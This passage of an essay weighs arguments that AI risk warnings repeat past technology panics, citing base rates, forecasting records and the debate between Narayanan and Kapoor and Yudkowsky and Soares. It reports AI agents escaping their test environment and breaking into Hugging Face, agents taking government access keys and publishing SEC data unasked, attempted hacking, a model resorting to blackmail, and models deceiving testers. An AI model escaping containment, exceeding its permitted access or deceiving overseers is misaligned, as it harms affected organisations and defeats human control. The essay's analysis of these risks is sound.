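A defender of LeCun can answer that AI won't jump from harmless to all-powerful, so engineers will learn from the small failures of weaker systems. Both sides can cite an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused parts of its development of advanced models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). LeCun's defender can say that engineering is supposed to work this way, because the failure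 was modest and the company responded. A critic can reply that the engineers believed they had contained the agents, and that a stronger system might escape the same way without leaving them time to respond.

### Whether the alarm is marketing

Some sceptics grant that the people giving the warnings understand AI, but argue that their motives make them untrustworthy. LeCun told Axios in May 2026, "Don't listen to CEOs," arguing that they stand to gain by making their products sound powerful.

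Luccioni and LaCroix developed this suspicion into a theory in November 2026. They argue that the panic over AI is an inverted moral panic, in which the heads of AI companies spread the alarm themselves instead of denouncing outsiders, and the folk devil is an imaginary, almost all-powerful version of their own software.

On this account, the alarm helps the companies by advertising their products and distracting people from present harms. It may also lead governments to supply cheap energy and relax environmental rules so that their own country develops the technology first, and expensive licensing requirements might keep out smaller competitors.

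They use the Hugging Face incident as an example, arguing that talk of "rogue" agents makes a security failure by OpenAI look like the unpredictable behaviour of a machine. This is a useful warning about language, since a company should answer for what its software does. But OpenAI could be at fault because it had built agents it couldn't contain, in which case the incident also supports the worry about control.

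The theory offers a good explanation for why a company would do something as strange as saying that its product might kill everyone and then raising billions to build a better one, since talk of enormous power does attract investors. But it explains other facts less well.

Some of the warnings came before there was anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 1960, Wiener was already worried about machines that people could not stop. Bengio and Russell are university professors, and neither made his name by running an AI company.

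Executives in the same business also disagree. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported some form of slower or coordinated development in September 2026, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Zuckerberg and Huang have as much to sell as the others, so they would have reason to join in if alarm were simply good marketing. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since his company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative to the kind of AI model that he says won't reach human-level intelligence.

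Support for a slowdown is weak evidence of sincerity by itself, because the leading companies keep their lead if every company has to slow down together. It would be more convincing if the people giving the warnings suffered for giving them.

Some critics have resigned from leading AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, though he was 75 and had already had a long career. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would let former employees keep their shares. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him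 in its headline as accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which seems unlikely to be an advertisement for his former employers.

Most people who resign in public could have made more money by staying and keeping quiet, although resigning gains them attention, and sometimes donors or a book contract. Their resignations are good evidence that they believe what they say, but don't prove that they are right, because people have given up far more than a salary for beliefs that turned out to be false.

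For that reason, it would help if outsiders could check insiders' claims. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators offices and laptops inside AI companies and the same kind of access as employees, and Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. These evaluators could test whether a company's models behave as its executives say they do, though they could not determine whether AI will cause human extinction.

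## Whether the historical record transfers to AI

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI catastrophe from first principles, but one way to estimate it is to look at what happened with earlier technologies. This is reasonable only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter, which is the fourth premise of the argument from past panics. A few calculations show how much we could learn from the past even if the resemblance were close.

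### When alarm is no evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 new technologies will prove seriously dangerous, and that people raise the alarm over 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 80 per cent of the safe ones. They will be alarmed about 80 dangerous technologies and 720 safe ones. If all you know about a technology is that it alarms people, the chance that it is dangerous is 80 in 800, or 10 per cent, the same as before you heard the alarm.

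The best argument sceptics of AI risk can draw from history is that if people fear nearly everything new, their fear of AI is no evidence that AI is dangerous, and critics of AI don't strengthen their case by quoting opinion polls.

But the alarm hasn't made the technology look any safer either. Of the 800 alarms, 720 were false, which matches the original assumption that nine technologies in ten are safe. Alarm would be reassuring only if safe technologies were more likely to cause it than dangerous ones.

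Past panics also don't weaken other evidence that a technology is dangerous. Suppose 10 per cent of technologies are dangerous, and engineers have a test that 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones fail. A technology that fails the test has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, regardless of how many people once feared safe technologies such as bicycles.

| What you know about the technology (illustrative) | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that it is dangerous |
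|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It alarms people, as 80% of both kinds do | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| It alarms people, as 80% of dangerous and 40% of safe ones do | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| It failed the engineers' test | 60 | 90 | 40% |

Some of the critics' other arguments are no better than fear, but a sceptic who says this of all of them has to show it for each one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them, which as evidence is more like a failed test than a newspaper reader's fear.

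### Choosing the reference class

Sceptics usually take the starting figure of 10 per cent from a broad class of past cases, and a narrower class can give a very different figure. Suppose somebody has collected 200 public warnings about technology and checked them all.

| Class of warning (illustrative) | Number | Sound | Share that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public warnings | 200 | 80 | 40% |
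| From builders who named a mechanism | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| From everyone else | 180 | 67 | 37% |
| That the technology would end the world | 10 | 0 | 0% |

By "named a mechanism" I mean nothing grand: the builder explained how the harm would come about, as Szilard could with the chain reaction.

 

Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could kill everyone fits three of these rows, in which 40, 65 and 0 per cent of the warnings were sound. A critic will prefer the row for warnings from builders (65 per cent), and a sceptic will prefer the row for warnings about the end of the world (0 per cent). The narrower classes are also small. The builders' row has only 20 warnings, so the true share of sound ones could easily be anything from 43 to 82 per cent.

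Warnings from people who helped build a technology have a mixed record. Szilard was right about the bomb, but Wiener was wrong about unemployment. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments in the new field of genetic engineering. The mechanism they feared was that bacteria that live in the human gut might pick up genes for drug resistance or from tumour viruses, and then spread. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, the work went ahead under strict safety rules. No epidemics followed, even after governments relaxed most of the rules, so the fear was probably much too strong, although the scientists who raised it were leading experts.

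The fairest way to choose a reference class is to do it before counting how many warnings were right, using features that plausibly affect whether a warning is right. A class as broad as "technology" includes both vaccines and nerve gas, and an average over things so different is a poor guide to either, though a broad class can be defended because nobody has built superhuman AI and so nobody knows which narrower class it belongs to.

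Some leading sceptics don't use base rates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that an insurer can price car insurance from past accidents and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but that AI risk has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model. They direct this argument at critics who estimate the probability of doom, but it applies equally to sceptics who say that past panics make doom unlikely.

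### A record with no extinctions

No technology has ever wiped out humanity. Under the rule of succession, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials has a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next trial. With no extinctions, *s* is zero and the chance is 1/(*n* + 2).

The estimate then depends on what counts as a trial. If every one of 10,000 inventions counts, the chance that the next one kills everybody is about 0.01 per cent. If only 100 major technologies count, it is about 1 per cent. If only technologies that scientists seriously investigated as a possible end of the world count, and there have been three, it is 20 per cent. These counts are illustrative, and the last result is not a forecast, because with so few trials it comes mostly from Laplace's assumption that every possible rate was equally likely at the start.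 With no trials at all, his rule gives 50 per cent, which is far too high for an ordinary product such as a new hair clip.

Survivors also could only have observed a record without extinctions. Imagine 1,000 safe planets, where no invention can kill everyone, and 1,000 risky ones, where each of ten inventions has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. After all ten inventions, about 349 of the risky planets still have inhabitants (0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.349). Historians on all 1,349 surviving planets will find the same record of no extinctions.

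Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this "anthropic shadow" makes survivors underestimate the risk. On a strong version of that view, a historian learns nothing from a clean record, because no historian could have seen any other kind, and should still think the two kinds of planet equally likely. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. If so, a historian could reason that 1,000 of the 1,349 surviving planets are safe, so the chance of living on a risky one has fallen from 50 to 26 per cent. A perfect record would then be some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than most people would expect.

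Survivors can learn more from accidents that fell short of extinction. If dangerous inventions usually cause smaller disasters first, people who have seen few of them have better grounds for confidence. The difficulty applies only to extinction, because people survive other harms, such as mass unemployment, and can record them.

### The case for continuity

Pessimists Archive uses history to show how often people worried needlessly about technologies, while Narayanan and Kapoor use it to study how technologies spread. They use "normal" to mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained a tool. They expect AI to do the same over decades.

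"AI as Normal Technology" separates three steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations change how they work in order to use those products. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, almost 40 years after Edison's first power station. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

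Forty per cent of American adults had used generative AI two years after its first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, and that trying a chatbot differs from reorganising an office around it.

Another argument for continuity concerns where the fear came from. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. On the other side, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Claims about why a view arose or became popular provide little evidence about what AI will do.

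Critics usually give four reasons for thinking that AI is different.

### Replacing thought as well as muscle

A tractor replaced only some of what a farm worker could do, whereas AI can do some of the thinking that people have always relied on for work when machines took over other tasks. The simplest reply is that machines have replaced thought before, since "computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations.

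Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is another tool, so the right comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking it. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both.

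The best-known measure of how much thinking AI can do is the time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, but it doesn't necessarily work for that long itself.

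AI models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling every 3.6 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

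AI models appear less capable on work inside companies than their test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research tasks. The estimated length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too.

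The critics are right that AI is replacing thought across a much wider range of tasks than the calculator did, and that range is growing quickly. For now, people have a clear advantage in judgement. But a sceptic who relies on that advantage is making a forecast about AI, and can't base it on the history of looms.

### Acting on its own

Unlike a loom, which stopped when the weaver went home, an AI agent can pursue a task for hours, choosing its own steps, and it may take some that nobody wanted.

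Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary engineering can deal with this. A company can give a system access only to what it needs, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit, and make its actions reversible. They also expect people to come to trust systems gradually. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard a system that only pretends to behave as an engineering problem too, and think AI can help detect the pretense.

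The events of 2026 partly test whether the historical record transfers to AI. OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models after the July break-out involving an unreleased model (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training again in September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that over the summer, agents gathering information from the Department of Education found keys that developers use to access government data. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked them to do. The outside evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

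No secret information seems to have leaked, and OpenAI paused training, added safeguards and resumed in October. It says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that engineers make a technology normal by making fixes like these.

But the July break-out is a problem for another part of their case. They argue that the risks of AI come mainly from its use in the world, so slow adoption gives people time to adapt. Slow adoption would protect an office from a bad product, but it wouldn't protect the internet from a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has adopted it.

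### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more precise version of the critics' objection to LeCun's turbojet comparison. They argue that engineers can experiment on a system before it is strong enough to kill everyone, but after that their methods have to work the first time.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there is such a sharp line between before and after. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, powerful enough to cause trouble but weak enough to correct. Likewise, they argue, if parents used genetic engineering to have cleverer children, generation after generation, society would have many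 chances to notice a problem before the enhanced people could defeat everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI improving slowly would make little difference to the danger. They compare AI to enslaved young dragons, which will act together to burn their captors once they are adults, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, and that real AI models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

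A middle stage helps only if people can see the weaker systems' faults and those faults resemble the ones in stronger systems. Obedience in a model that can't resist is weak evidence that a model able to resist would obey. Still, gradual progress makes useful warnings more likely, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that people are getting some.

Some earlier technologies have done permanent damage, as leaded petrol did to children's intelligence. But governments could always stop the sale of leaded petrol once they decided to, and the critics fear losing the power to make that kind of decision about AI.

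### Change that outruns adjustment

Society had decades to adapt to electricity. Critics fear that AI will allow much less time, especially if it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that this process will begin within two to ten years and overturn any claim about what AI can't do. It also disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress.

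Some evidence suggests that the loop is starting. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

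Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes models easier to train. It says that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up.

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved closer to their critics on this point. In November 2026 they and a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation to study what holds back AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they say they expect AI to keep improving quickly and that they take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they still think people and institutions will set the pace of change. For example, a drug that AI discovers in a day must still go through clinical trials. They want to find out how to make trials faster instead of treating the delay as the end of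 the argument.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. The loop in which AI helps design better AI may be close if research depends mostly on writing and testing code, but it may be slow to start if research depends mostly on judgement about what to try next. Earlier machines such as the loom offer no evidence either way, because they didn't help design their successors.

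### Whether anyone can test the warnings

Barnett and colleagues' more basic complaint is that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's threats as evidence of alien motives, but explain its friendliness by saying that its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. He might, but nobody should believe it without a specific reason.

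They also argue that six examples of bad behaviour, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence of alien motives, fit human motives better because people do the same things. The examples include a model that resorted to blackmail and another that praised Hitler.

The complaint is a strong one. If a theory and its rival both predict friendly chatbots, friendly chatbots are no evidence for either, just as alarm about every new technology is no evidence about which ones are dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't explain away good behaviour and then count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory when a milder theory also predicts it. Their theory has too little direct evidence to justify the near certainty in the title of their book.

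It doesn't follow that the danger is small. One commenter on the essay argued that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so we should expect no evidence of it from weaker ones whether or not the danger is real. Another pointed out that even human motives could make a superhuman machine dangerous, since people can be selfish.

Some of the critics' claims can also be tested now. The critics predicted that models would learn to follow the letter of an instruction but not its intent, and to deceive the people testing them. Either prediction could have proved wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception.

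Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true size might be zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the matter. The AI Futures Project objects to putting such risks in a separate category and giving them less attention. Astronomers responded to the asteroid risk by studying it more closely, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research to reduce the uncertainty about AI.

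Sceptics, too, should have to make predictions that can be tested. The claim that every earlier panic came to nothing would fit the facts just as well the day before a disaster as it does now. Narayanan and Kapoor do better than most sceptics by naming tasks at which they expect AI not to beat people.

### How sceptical forecasters have done

Some forecasters have used the argument from past cases to estimate the risk from AI. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, while the worried group, all specialists, put it at 20 per cent. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence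 before abandoning it. Neither side changed its estimate much after weeks of discussion.

Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group was about how quickly AI might do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. Their forecasts were closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of such harm and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

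Cautious forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2025 the institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave AI little chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025. Across four questions about AI's abilities, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent. But people who did well on short-term questions gave much the same estimates of extinction risk as people who did badly, so the results don't show whose long-term view to trust.

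Even people who expect rapid AI progress have struggled to predict its pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that METR's best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from five, and she called her forecast much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her original forecast, but it had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

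Forecasters who extend the curves can overshoot too. Naam calculates that the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, implied task lengths more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's data. Economists who relied on past experience to predict that employment would hold up have done well so far. Base rates seem to have been a poor guide to what AI can do but a better guide to how quickly the economy responds. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, though nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

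### The critics' own analogies

Critics of AI also choose their precedents, most often nuclear weapons. This example has the same weakness as coffee, because they picked it knowing how it turned out, in this case that the danger was real. Nuclear weapons do prove that scientists can build something capable of killing millions and that some of them can see it coming. This refutes the claim that feared technological catastrophes never happen, but it can't show that AI belongs in the same class as nuclear weapons.

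AI and nuclear weapons differ in important ways. A bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off, and physicists could calculate its effects in advance. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), which takes the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously, says that AI is a general-purpose technology involving many private companies, whereas nuclear weapons began inside governments. The book's publisher, the Federation of American Scientists, was founded by people who had worked on the bomb.

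The difference affects what governments could do. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that these controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Critics answer that the most advanced AI needs special chips that only a few companies can make. But the comparison with uranium is imperfect, because chips have many harmless uses and models can be copied.

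Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, because a country that neglects reactor safety mostly harms itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Their comparison also depends on AI accidents staying local, which is disputed.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but that record is less reassuring than it looks. From it, Laplace's rule gives about a 1.2 per cent chance of use in war in the next year, and about a 38 per cent chance of at least one use in the next fifty years. Few people would call a technology with those odds safe, though the rule is as crude here as it was for extinctions.

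Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving children, yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. They argue that developers will likewise train AI towards one goal and get a machine that pursues a different one.

Barnett and colleagues find an important flaw in the analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution could shape the brain only indirectly, through genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts the connections inside an AI model directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably come to condemn it too. But unlike an AI model, a child starts with a human brain, which was ready to learn human morals before anyone taught it any.
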